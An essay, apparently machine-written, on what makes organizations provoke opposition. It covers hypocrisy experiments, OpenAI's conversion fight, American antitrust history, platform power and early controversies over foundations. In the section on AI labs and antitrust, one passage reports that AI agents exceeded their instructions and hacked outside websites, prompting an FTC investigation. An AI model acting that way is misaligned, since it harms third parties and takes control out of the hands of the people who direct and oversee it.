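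*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) argues that people treat praise, trust and status as rewards for sacrifice, and regard anyone who collects them without one as a kind of cheat. If so, being open about a selfish motive should help. In a new version of the volunteering story, with 798 participants, the man told the woman beforehand that he was only there because he wanted to date her. His scores at the shelter and the coffee shop were then almost identical, at 5.07 and 5.09. About a third of the gap closed because people thought less of the man at the coffee shop, so honesty helped the shelter volunteer less than the similar scores suggest.

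A second line of research concerns people who condemn what they do themselves. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that such people anger others by sending a false signal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 participants in their first study read stories about cheating in an exam, taking performance-enhancing drugs, missing a deadline and infidelity. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only if they didn't know how the character behaved. In the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than directly denying having done it.

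The third study compared ratings of characters who behaved the same way but had said different things about that behavior. In one story, a woman discussed illegal music downloads with a friend and later downloaded music herself. She and similar characters received an average rating of about 45 (higher is better) when they had said nothing about their own conduct or beliefs, 36 when they had falsely denied the behavior, and 32 when they had called it morally wrong. A later replication with 338 people found the same large gap between hypocrites and those who had kept quiet, but the gap between hypocrites and liars was small enough to be due to chance.

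In the fourth study, some hypocrites admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned, and participants judged them no more harshly than wrongdoers who had kept quiet. In the fifth study, confessing to an unrelated offense of similar seriousness did not help. Jordan and her coauthors conclude that people object to the undeserved credit rather than the inconsistency itself.

Organizations would not necessarily fare better by lowering their stated standards. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies, with 3,545 participants in total, in which people were penalized for admitting to flexible standards, such as the view that lying is sometimes acceptable, and sometimes penalized more than hypocrites were. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, conclude that hypocrites often, but not always, incur an extra penalty. In two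 experiments with 962 people, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* found that people blamed environmentally harmful acts more if the person had spoken out for climate protection, but less so if the hypocrite belonged to their own political side.

All of these experiments measure disapproval, mostly of imaginary individuals and within minutes of reading about them. None required participants to act on their disapproval, for example by attending a public hearing. The experiments make it plausible that professed ideals add to the anger against an organization, but they can't show that the anger leads anyone to organize.

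### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI gave its critics an unusually clear standard for judging it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and announced that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, but limited investors' returns and kept the nonprofit in control. In December 2024 the company proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have received shares and given up control.

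EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and labor groups, asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan and make sure that wealth built up under a charitable mission went to independent charity. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, AI researchers and legal scholars published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, to keep the nonprofit in charge.

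Competitors also opposed the plan. Meta, which develops its own AI models, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 urging him to block it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused his request to halt the conversion before a trial.

In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to keep charitable assets devoted to their stated purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the opponents had to persuade those two states' attorneys general and did not need a boycott or a mass movement. An ordinary company could have abandoned a similar promise just by announcing the change. In terms of the formula for collective action, OpenAI's legal form greatly reduced the number of people whose help its opponents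 needed.

They got part of what they wanted. In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would remain in control. Meanwhile, the company subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. In October 2025 it completed a revised conversion, which neither attorney general opposed. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. One of the foundation's committees can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

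However, the limit on investors' returns disappeared, and the coalition did not get an independent charity. When the conversion took effect, the foundation and the company had nearly the same board members, which gave critics reason to doubt that the foundation would ever overrule the company.

The campaign fits the research on hypocrisy well, because its organizers quoted OpenAI's own words and asked officials to enforce them. Newman and Cain's work suggests why this hurt OpenAI. A company partly owned by a charity looks generous next to Meta or Google, but opponents compared OpenAI with the nonprofit it had promised to be.

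Self-interest can explain much of the same opposition. OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, so California charities had reason to care who would control the money. OpenAI's competitors stood to gain if it had more trouble raising capital. But these interests alone would probably not have been enough to produce the opposition. Meta would presumably have liked to stop its other competitors from raising money too, yet it had no charitable promise to use against them.

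### Lawsuits over safety, and labs that promised less

Attorneys general soon began examining OpenAI's assurances about its product. In September 2025, while still reviewing the company's conversion, Bonta and Jennings wrote to it about deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with states on rules for all AI companies.

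These suits also use a company's statements against it, but the statements are more ordinary than a promise to benefit humanity. Any business that tells parents its product is safe could be accused of misleading them. In October 2023 more than 40 states sued Meta, accusing it of misleading the public about the dangers of Instagram and Facebook to young people. Meta had never been a charity, and it faced several times as many states as OpenAI has. The number of young users and the seriousness of the alleged harm probably explain these cases better than either company's ideals.

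Musk's xAI is a more direct comparison. It was founded in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, with the stated aim of understanding the universe. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, months after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. No coalition of charities formed to stop the change, and the public did not hear of it for more than a year.

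The difference fits the idea that broken promises provoke opposition, but xAI was also younger, smaller and less famous than OpenAI, and had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. It also made the change quietly, whereas OpenAI announced its plan and needed the consent of officials. Comparing only two companies can't show how much each of these differences contributed.

xAI had promised less, but that did not protect it when its product injured people. In January 2026, people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real women and children and spread them on X, Musk's social network. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X, and Bonta began one into xAI. Governments moved against Grok within weeks, whereas OpenAI's conversion took about ten months from proposal to completion.

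## Market power and the campaigns against monopoly

OpenAI's critics could hold it to a charitable promise, but most powerful companies have never made one. Americans who want to restrain such companies have usually turned to antitrust law, which restricts agreements, mergers and other conduct that weaken competition. The name comes from the trusts of the 1880s, in which the owners of competing firms handed their shares to one board of trustees that ran all the firms. The Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade and makes it illegal to monopolize a market. A company may legally dominate a market because customers prefer its product, but it may not win or keep that position by improperly shutting out rivals.

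If power itself provokes resistance, the largest companies should face antitrust campaigns however they use their size. Many economists think the law should respond only to harm to consumers, and consumers might demand action when prices rise. Olson's account of the collective action problem suggests that smaller businesses are more likely to organize, because each loses far more than a customer does and many already belong to a trade association. American history allows some comparison of these explanations, because several of the most hated monopolists were lowering their prices.

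### Railroads and oil

In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws to control what railroads charged. People called them the Granger laws after the Grange, a society founded in 1867 to educate farmers and relieve their isolation. It had roughly 800,000 members by 1875. Many farmers could reach only one railroad, and through the Grange they found that their neighbors resented it too.

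Railroad rates were generally falling in these years, so high prices alone don't explain the anger. Shippers objected to railroads charging less where they had competitors than where they had none. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1886, the Wabash railroad had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer.

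Farmers also had help from merchants and oil producers. The historian George Miller gave merchants much of the credit for the Granger laws. Merchants in Iowa's Mississippi River towns were losing trade because railroads carried crops past them to Chicago at low rates. New York merchants and Pennsylvania oil producers later lobbied for the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, the first federal law to regulate railroads.

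The oil producers' interest in railroads dated from 1872, when several railroads secretly agreed to raise their rates for everyone and pay part of the money back to a group of refiners that included John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Standard would have received 40 cents for each barrel of crude oil it shipped to Cleveland and the same for each barrel its competitors shipped there. When the plan leaked, producers in western Pennsylvania held mass meetings and stopped selling crude oil to the refiners involved. The railroads abandoned the plan within weeks, but by then Rockefeller had bought most of the competing refineries in Cleveland.

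Standard Oil refined only about a tenth of American oil when producers organized against it. By 1880 it refined about 90%, and it kept most of the market for decades before the federal government sued it in 1906. Its share had fallen to roughly two thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court broke it into 34 companies. Size is therefore a poor guide to when opposition formed or succeeded. The government took so long to sue partly because there was no federal antitrust law until 1890, and judges at first interpreted that law cautiously.

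Consumers had little obvious reason to lead the campaign against Standard Oil. The price of kerosene, its main product, fell from about 30 cents a gallon at the end of the 1860s to less than 10 cents in the 1880s. Standard was not solely responsible for the drop, since crude oil had become cheaper and refining more efficient. Prices might have fallen further with more competition, but few households would have noticed the missed savings.

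The journalist Ida Tarbell gave the public a different reason to care about Standard Oil, which was its unfair methods. *McClure's Magazine* published her history of the company in 19 parts between 1902 and 1904. She documented the secret rebates and showed how the company spied on competitors' shipments. Tarbell had grown up among independent oil producers, including her father, and her brother worked for a rival company, so her history was partly the losing side's account. Still, she wrote in her autobiography that she had never objected to Standard's size or wealth, but that "they had never played fair, and that ruined their greatness for me."

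In 1906 a federal investigation confirmed that Standard Oil was still benefiting from secret railroad rates, and the government sued that November. Small producers hurt by such rates had made the same accusation for more than thirty years. Tarbell's work spread their grievance, and President Theodore Roosevelt, who wanted to show that the government could control big business, was willing to act on it.

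### Beef and the first antitrust law

Around 1880, Chicago meat packers such as Gustavus Swift began to ship beef in refrigerated railroad cars. Until then, Eastern butchers had bought live cattle, which lost weight on the journey and were partly inedible. Chicago beef was cheaper, and it put many local slaughterhouses out of business.

In *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust*, the economist Gary Libecap (1992) argues that Congress passed the Sherman Act and the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 partly in response to the same concern about the Chicago packers. Local slaughterhouses were losing customers to the packers, and farmers who sold livestock to the packers blamed them for low cattle prices. Other small businesses and farmers had similar fears about their own industries, which widened support for a general antitrust law.

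The butchers also warned that refrigerated beef came from diseased animals, and several states passed inspection laws that would have kept it out. Minnesota required inspectors to examine cattle in the state within 24 hours before slaughter, which no Chicago packer could arrange. The Supreme Court struck down this law in 1890. Some of the concern about disease was probably sincere, but the text of an inspection law may not show whether it was meant to protect health or butchers.

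Libecap says only that worries about the packers partly explain the laws. The House passed the Sherman Act 242 to 0, and only one senator voted against it, which suggests either broad hostility to trusts or a text vague enough for almost anyone to support. The beef case does show that a monopoly can make enemies without raising prices, since competitors feared the packers' low prices.

### The campaign against chain stores

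The conflict between low prices and small business was clearest in the campaign against chain stores. By 1930, the Great Atlantic and Pacific Tea Company (A&P) had more than 15,000 grocery stores, and all chains together made about a fifth of American retail sales. Chains bought in bulk and often charged less than independent shops.

W. K. Henderson, who owned a radio station in Shreveport, Louisiana, attacked chain stores on air and started a merchants' association to fight them. According to Corporate Research Project's *Fighting Chains Stores Past and Present*, the association held a convention of several thousand delegates in 1930. Its growth slowed when people suspected Henderson of using it to make money, and labor activists learned that a foundry he owned had fought unions. The wider movement mostly avoided boycotts. Its leaders seem to have recognized that shoppers would not give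 up the lowest prices in town, particularly during a depression.

They asked legislatures for help instead. More than half of the states taxed chain stores before the Second World War. Indiana's 1929 tax was $3 a year for a single store and $25 for each store beyond a company's twentieth. Louisiana's 1934 law based the rate on the number of stores a chain had nationwide and charged the largest chains $550 for each store in the state. These laws explicitly penalized size, but they were also what the owner of a single store would ask for. In 1936 Congress passed the Robinson-Patman Act, which limited the discounts suppliers could give large buyers. A lawyer for the wholesale grocers' association wrote the first draft.

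The sociologists Paul Ingram and Hayagreeva Rao compared how states passed taxes on chain stores with how they repealed them. Whether a state passed a tax depended on its own politics and on the example of states that had already done so. Independent merchants did business in every town, which helped them in state legislatures. The chains were stronger nationally. They challenged the taxes in the Supreme Court and formed alliances with labor unions and farmers' cooperatives.

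The chains had to give these allies something in return. In 1936 they ran a sales campaign to help California peach growers sell a surplus, and later that year California voters rejected a chain-store tax that the legislature had passed. A&P, which had resisted unions, began signing contracts with them in the late 1930s. Union leaders then helped defeat a federal tax that would have cost the company many times its annual profits. The movement failed to stop the chains, but it made them share some of their gains with other organized groups.

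The campaign also weakened because the economy improved, the chains' growth slowed, and new laws let manufacturers set minimum retail prices, which gave independent stores some protection. It is therefore hard to say how much difference the alliances made, but the sequence suggests that a company can lose many of its opponents without shrinking if it gives other groups a reason to want it to survive.

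### Did big business want the rules?

Gabriel Kolko, a left-wing historian, thought accounts like these gave the opponents of big business too much credit. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), he argued that business leaders themselves sought much of the federal regulation that Congress passed between 1900 and 1916. Mergers had failed to end competition, and large firms hoped that national rules would stabilize their markets and replace stricter state laws.

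The railroads are his best example. Large shippers such as Standard Oil had been forcing them to pay rebates, and railroads supported the Elkins Act of 1903, which made rebates illegal. The big meat packers accepted the principle of federal inspection in 1906, although they fought over who would pay. Inspection reassured foreign buyers, and its costs fell harder on small competitors. Opponents of AI safety rules now similarly accuse the AI labs of supporting regulation that benefits them.

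Kolko's evidence explains the details of these laws better than it explains why people demanded them. A company that expects regulation will try to influence it, and its later support doesn't prove that it started the campaign. The packers had spent years resisting proposals from ranchers, butchers and reformers before they settled for inspection. The railroads did not keep a friendly regulator for long. In 1911 the Interstate Commerce Commission refused them a general rate increase.

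Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who had argued against that increase, offered the main alternative to explanations based on business interests. He believed that concentrated private power endangered democracy even if it made goods cheaper, because people who depend on a few large employers and suppliers lose the independence that self-government requires. Brandeis joined the Supreme Court in 1916. When the Court struck down part of Florida's chain-store tax in 1933, he wrote in dissent that a state should be free to limit the size of corporations, and cited an estimate that 200 companies controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth.

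*The Anti-Chain Store Movement, Localist Ideology, and the Remnants of the Progressive Constitution* finds that legislators took such arguments seriously. Grocers had their own reasons to repeat them, but they needed the votes of people who owned no shop and would pay more for food. Appealing to the independence of small towns gave those people a reason to agree.

Brandeis's modern followers include the legal scholars Lina Khan and Tim Wu. Khan became known in 2017 for an article arguing that Amazon could harm competition while keeping prices low, and she led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, from 2021 to 2025. Their opponents want judges to ask mainly whether conduct hurts consumers, as American courts have done since the late 1970s. *The Process of Creative Destruction, Illustrated* (2022), published by ITIF, a think tank that technology companies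 help to fund, describes much antitrust activism as protection for small producers. It quotes the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who says nobody has offered a viable theory for protecting small businesses at consumers' expense.

That argument is about what the law should do and does not answer the historical question. In each of these cases, businesses losing money to a larger company helped organize the opposition. Fear of the larger company's size seems to have made other people more willing to join them. None of the cases shows consumers organizing on their own because a monopolist had overcharged them.

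### Why customers defend large companies

Today's largest technology companies have a daily relationship with hundreds of millions of voters, which Standard Oil lacked. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call the resulting influence "platform power." A platform here means a company that connects large groups of people, as Amazon connects shoppers with sellers and Uber connects passengers with drivers. Once people have built their routines around a platform, politicians hesitate to interfere with it, even if nobody lobbies them. A company needs a large market share to have this power, but not a monopoly.

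Both affection and dependence matter in this account. Customers depend on their electric company but rarely love it, so they are happy for the state to control its prices. Many people love Lego but could easily live without it. Amazon's customers both like and rely on it. Platform companies took five of the top six places in a 2018 brand ranking by the polling firm YouGov.

Companies can also turn this passive support into action. Uber added buttons to its app that let passengers object to a proposed regulation without writing a letter or attending a hearing. This solved its customers' collective action problem and let Uber decide what message officials would receive.

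Culpepper and Thelen expect this support to fail in two situations. One is a conflict between users and the company. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through companies such as Google and Facebook. The European Parliament was already working on a little-known privacy law, which became prominent and considerably stricter after the revelations. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data for political campaigns. In a poll soon afterwards, 56% of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. Google came second with 5%.

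Support can also fail when an issue leads people to think as citizens, who care about the country, rather than as consumers, who care about price and convenience. In the United States, Uber presented its dispute with taxi companies as a choice between innovation and a local monopoly. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions made the dispute about taxes, saying that Uber's drivers avoided paying them and so weakened the welfare state. The country's largest union paid for comic videos about a man named Poul Uberman, whose colleagues and mother-in-law explain how his new service is hurting public services. The videos had more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber left Denmark in 2017.

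Experiments give the idea some support. In a Japanese study that Culpepper and Thelen cite, reminding people of their role as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%. The effect is modest and concerns trade, not regulation of a company people use every day. In the Danish case, the unions are large and rich, so they might have beaten Uber even with a different message. Culpepper and Thelen present their cases as illustrations and say that the subject is too new for a systematic test.

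Users protect a company best if they vote where the decision is made. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city that regulates it, whereas Airbnb's guests live elsewhere. In New York, hotel owners, hotel unions, tenants and housing advocates formed a coalition against Airbnb and spent $3 million on their campaign. Airbnb's many satisfied customers couldn't vote there. The company later took its case to the European Union, where many more of its guests were constituents.

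### The cases against Google, Meta and Amazon

Culpepper and Thelen predicted that courts and competition authorities, which don't depend on consumers' votes, would pose the greatest threat to platforms. Soon afterwards, the federal government and groups of states brought the most ambitious American antitrust cases in two decades.

| Target and year of suit | Main accusation | Result by December 2026 |
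|---|---|---|
| Google, search (2020) | Paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default | Google lost in 2024, but the judge still allowed the payments; both sides have appealed |
| Google, advertising software (2023) | Made publishers use one of its products to get access to another | Google lost in 2025, but the judge refused to break up the business |
| Meta (2020) | Bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors | Meta won in 2025; the FTC has appealed |
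| Amazon (2023) | Punished sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere | The trial is due in 2027 |

Officials from both parties sued Google. Vaheesan (2026) recounts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the first Trump administration and 11 states brought the search case, and the Biden administration and eight states brought the advertising case. Google was paying partners billions of dollars a year for default placement, including an estimated $20 billion to Apple in 2022.

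Businesses had complaints in most of these cases. Yelp and other competitors had complained about Google's search results for years, and the chief executives of Microsoft and DuckDuckGo testified against Google at the search trial. News publishers depended on Google's advertising software. Independent sellers, who account for most of the items sold on Amazon, had long protested its fees and rules. In 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, alleging that it overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

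The Meta case fits this pattern less well. Meta's services are free to users, and the FTC mainly argued that people would have had better social networks if Instagram and WhatsApp had stayed independent. No large group of businesses was in the position of the local butchers. Yet 46 states filed a parallel suit on the same day as the FTC. Politicians of both parties had become hostile to Facebook after Cambridge Analytica and several disputes over what it allowed people to post. Their hostility probably did more to bring about the case than any competitor did.

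Consumers have taken part mainly through lawyers. Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit* describes a suit by online shoppers who say that Amazon's pricing policies made them pay more for goods on Walmart's and eBay's sites. A judge has allowed part of the suit to proceed as a class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position. The lawyers hope to be paid from the winnings, so millions of small losses can support a case that no single shopper would bring.

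Legislation was less successful than litigation, as the theory of platform power would predict. In 2022 the US Senate considered a bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products. Amazon warned that it could endanger fast Prime delivery, and an industry group ran advertisements with the slogan "Don't Break What Works." The full Senate never voted on the bill. But the companies also lobbied heavily, so their popularity may not be why it failed. The European Union passed a stricter law the same year. Europeans use the same services, but fewer of their jobs and investments depend on the companies, which suggests that customers' dependence is only part of what protects a platform.

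The courts have ruled against Google but declined to break it up. Judge Amit Mehta let it keep paying for default placement, citing growing competition from AI and the harm a ban would do to partners such as Apple. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who had called Google's conduct toward publishers coercive, refused in 2026 to make it sell any of its advertising business, but she limited how it can favor itself. Vaheesan, who works for the Open Markets Institute, considers both remedies far too weak. The institute filed briefs supporting the government and belongs to the Brandeisian side of the debate. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that all three federal attempts to break up large technology companies have failed.

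Appeals could change this. The government told an appeals court in July that the search remedies were too weak, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), and the two sides have asked for a hearing as early as December 9. Meta is defending its victory partly by arguing that its services have changed. It says posts from friends make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If people mainly use these apps to watch strangers' videos, Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube and is harder to call a monopolist.

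These outcomes suggest that consumers can influence courts indirectly. Judges don't fear losing consumers' votes, but the law requires them to consider effects on competition and prices. A popular, cheap and rapidly changing product therefore gives a company better arguments in court as well as more support in Congress.

### Antitrust and the AI labs

Regulators began to examine AI companies' partnerships soon after ChatGPT became popular. Training a leading model requires enormous computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic obtained much of theirs from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also invested in them. In January 2024 the FTC ordered all five companies to hand over information about these deals. Its staff reported a year later that the investors had received shares of revenue, some rights of consultation or control, and commitments by the labs to spend much of the money on the investors'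 cloud services. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the staff worried that the deals could make it hard for labs to switch suppliers and for smaller developers to get computing power.

By March 2025, Britain's competition regulator had concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. In the Google search case, the US Justice Department at first asked the court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025, after Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete. When a small competitor's main source of money is a larger company, antitrust officials can hardly treat that funding as evidence of monopoly without considering how the competitor would be affected.

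In more recent complaints, as in the older cases, a business says a larger one is shutting it out. Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over an agreement that put ChatGPT on iPhones. In December 2025, after small chatbot companies and publishers had complained to regulators, the European Commission opened two investigations, one into Meta's restrictions on rival chatbots in WhatsApp and the other into Google's use of publishers' work in its AI products. Meta and Google were each already dominant in another market. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown extremely fast, but they compete fiercely with each other, with Google and with cheap Chinese models, so it is hard to call either a monopolist.

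The FTC's newest investigation concerns possible harm to consumers rather than competition. The agency confirmed in September 2026 that it was examining the dangers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). AI companies had recently disclosed cases in which their agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, exceeded instructions and hacked outside websites. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a small nonprofit that tests AI models. Because METR has no market power, the investigation looks much more like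 a response to the incidents than to the size of any organization.

It is hard to tell from polls whether people object to the labs' market power in particular. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of American adults said that social media companies had too much political power. In another that year, 58% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, while 21% had the opposite worry. People who want AI regulated may be thinking of jobs, safety or false information, and an antitrust case would address none of these directly. Americans have also become less willing to leave such matters to companies. In a 2018 survey cited by Culpepper and Thelen, only 39% wanted the government to restrict false information online, but by 2023 the figure had risen to 55%.

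More than a billion people now use AI, far more than defended Uber. These users protect the industry as a whole better than they protect any one company. A politician who tried to ban chatbots would offend a great many voters, but if a regulator restricted only ChatGPT, most users could switch to a competitor the same day. Easy switching weakens the case that a lab is a monopoly, but it also gives the lab's users less reason to defend it.

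Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many of them protested that the company restored the old model to paying customers within days. But they were organizing against OpenAI to keep one of its products, and nobody knows whether they would make the same effort to defend the company from a government.

The two best tests so far point in different directions. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. Culpepper and Thelen would expect this split between a regulator that does not answer to voters and a politician who does. But in March 2024 TikTok urged its 170 million American users to call Congress about a bill that would ban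 the app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The calls overwhelmed congressional offices, yet a House committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to none. Some members took the calls as proof of the influence they feared. The bill became law, although President Trump repeatedly delayed its enforcement, and the app was offline for less than a day.

Businesses that build products on the labs' models may have more reason to organize than the public does. Their position is somewhat like that of Amazon's sellers, since their supplier can also become their competitor. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a maker of programming software, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its Claude models with only a few days' notice. Windsurf complained publicly and found other computing capacity, but it was a single startup with alternatives, while the butchers and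 grocers faced the same threat in every town and had associations to speak for them.

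## Private money spent on public ends: the distrust of foundations

A private foundation is a tax-exempt body that usually gets its money from one donor, family or company and gives it away for purposes its board chooses. Most organized opponents of the companies in the antitrust cases were losing money to those companies. A foundation has no customers to overcharge and few competitors to drive out of business, but American politicians have investigated foundations repeatedly since the first large ones appeared in the early twentieth century, and in 1969 Congress placed them under stricter rules than other charities.

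### The Rockefeller charter

In March 1910, John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter a foundation that could work anywhere in the world on almost anything, including "any and all of the elements of human progress." He had already set aside about $50 million in Standard Oil shares for it. His adviser Frederick Gates welcomed a public fight because he expected Rockefeller's enemies to look bad trying to stop him from giving his money away. *Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013), a history the foundation itself published, describes how the plan failed.

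The bill was badly timed, reaching the Senate a week before the Justice Department filed its brief asking the Supreme Court to break up Standard Oil. Some senators suspected that the foundation was a device to protect the company. Others feared that charities funded by Standard Oil dividends would protest whenever the government took the company to court. Senator Jacob Gallinger, who sponsored the bill, replied that another Rockefeller charity, the General Education Board, had received nearly $53 million, and none of its beneficiaries had objected to the antitrust case.

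Rockefeller's lawyers offered large concessions in 1911. They would cap the foundation's assets at about $100 million and require it to spend all its income and, after 50 or 100 years, its capital too. A group of nine, including the president, the chief justice and the heads of five universities, could veto new trustees by majority vote.

Attorney General George Wickersham warned President Taft in writing that a small body of men with absolute control over so much income, and such indefinite purposes, might be "in the highest degree corrupt in its influence." He also asked whether Congress should perpetuate Rockefeller's wealth in his name while the government was trying to break up his company. Only the first objection, about unaccountable power, would apply to other large foundations.

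Congress had given Rockefeller's General Education Board a federal charter in 1903, but the board worked only on education, and the government had not yet sued Standard Oil. Andrew Carnegie also avoided such a fight when he set up the Carnegie Corporation in 1911, even though he eventually gave it about $135 million, more than Rockefeller was then proposing. He got its charter from New York State, so his critics in Congress could not vote against it.

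The House approved Rockefeller's bill in January 1913 by 152 votes to 65, but the session ended before the Senate voted. Senator Weldon Heyburn of Idaho had earlier held it up almost alone. He was not a typical opponent of big business, since he opposed the eight-hour day and child welfare laws. New York chartered the Rockefeller Foundation in May 1913 without any of the bill's concessions, so by blocking the bill, its opponents had lost the limits on the foundation's size and lifespan and the veto over its trustees.

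### Ludlow and the Walsh Commission

In April 1914, Colorado militiamen attacked a camp of striking miners and their families at Ludlow. Two women and eleven children suffocated in a pit under a burning tent. The Rockefellers controlled the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, the region's largest coal producer. John D. Rockefeller Jr. sat on its board and was also president of the new Rockefeller Foundation.

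A federal commission led by the lawyer Frank Walsh was already studying labor conflicts when it began to investigate the Rockefellers' charities as well as their mines. History Matters' *In the Hot Seat* reprints newspaper accounts of Walsh's questioning of Rockefeller Jr. in May 1915. Rockefeller admitted he could appoint and remove the mining company's directors, but he repeatedly referred Walsh to its managers for details of the violence. A law school dean testified that two Colorado colleges had each received $100,000 as a reward after their presidents signed a statement supporting the company. Rockefeller angrily denied any such motive. Some of Walsh's fellow commissioners thought his questioning looked hostile.

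The foundation had made its position worse by starting a study of industrial relations soon after the killings. Many people assumed the study was really meant to weaken unions, and the trustees ended it. They turned to public health and medical education, which, as Abrahamson and colleagues explain, had easily measured benefits that nearly everybody wanted.

The commission's staff recommended that Congress require federal charters for large, general-purpose foundations and limit their funds and powers. The commissioners could not agree on a joint report, and Congress did not adopt the recommendation. The investigation still changed what the foundation chose to fund.

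### A farm program with two paymasters

Ludlow also drew attention to an agreement that had attracted little notice for eight years. It was not exactly secret, but nobody had published it. In 1906, the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, was spreading across the South. The Department of Agriculture sent agents to teach farmers better methods, but it could spend federal money on this only in states the beetle had already reached. That year, the General Education Board agreed to pay for agents elsewhere. The department appointed and supervised them, and the board covered their salaries and costs, which came to $925,750 by 1914.

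When Senator William Kenyon of Iowa learned the details in May 1914, he accused the Rockefellers of using a "silent empire" of charities to control the government. Congress evidently valued the work, since it agreed that month to take over and pay for the whole program through the Smith-Lever Act, but it excluded the board.

Tarbert, in *Reconsidering Progressive Era Opposition to Foundation Activity*, doubts that fear of concentrated wealth was the main motive. Hoke Smith of Georgia, who sponsored the act in the Senate, was a white supremacist. He opposed letting the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, receive and distribute the money, as it had under the earlier arrangement. Tarbert argues that Smith and his allies wanted local officials to control federal spending, which in the South protected segregation. Tarbert calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and the explanation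 fits Smith better than Kenyon, who came from Iowa. But Kenyon's attack on the Rockefellers gave Smith an argument he could use with people who did not share his aims.

In 1917, Congress banned such arrangements throughout the government by prohibiting federal employees from taking a salary for their government work from anyone else. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Crandon v. United States* (1990), Justice Antonin Scalia noted that more than one agency had regularly hired people at nominal salaries while private organizations provided their real pay. An employee in that position might favor the organization paying them or fear losing the money. All the justices agreed that the modern version of the law did not cover lump sums that Boeing had paid to five executives just before they joined the government. An outside organization can therefore still make it easier for someone to enter public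 service, as long as it doesn't supplement their government salary afterwards.

### Searching for communists

Critics of the early foundations had mostly feared that the foundations would serve big business. In 1951, Edward Cox, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, accused foundations of helping communists. The Rockefeller Foundation had spent $45 million in China over 32 years, much of it on medicine, and Cox claimed that this money had helped the students and teachers who led the revolution there. His accusation was easier to believe because Alger Hiss, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had been convicted in 1950 of lying about his dealings with a Soviet spy.

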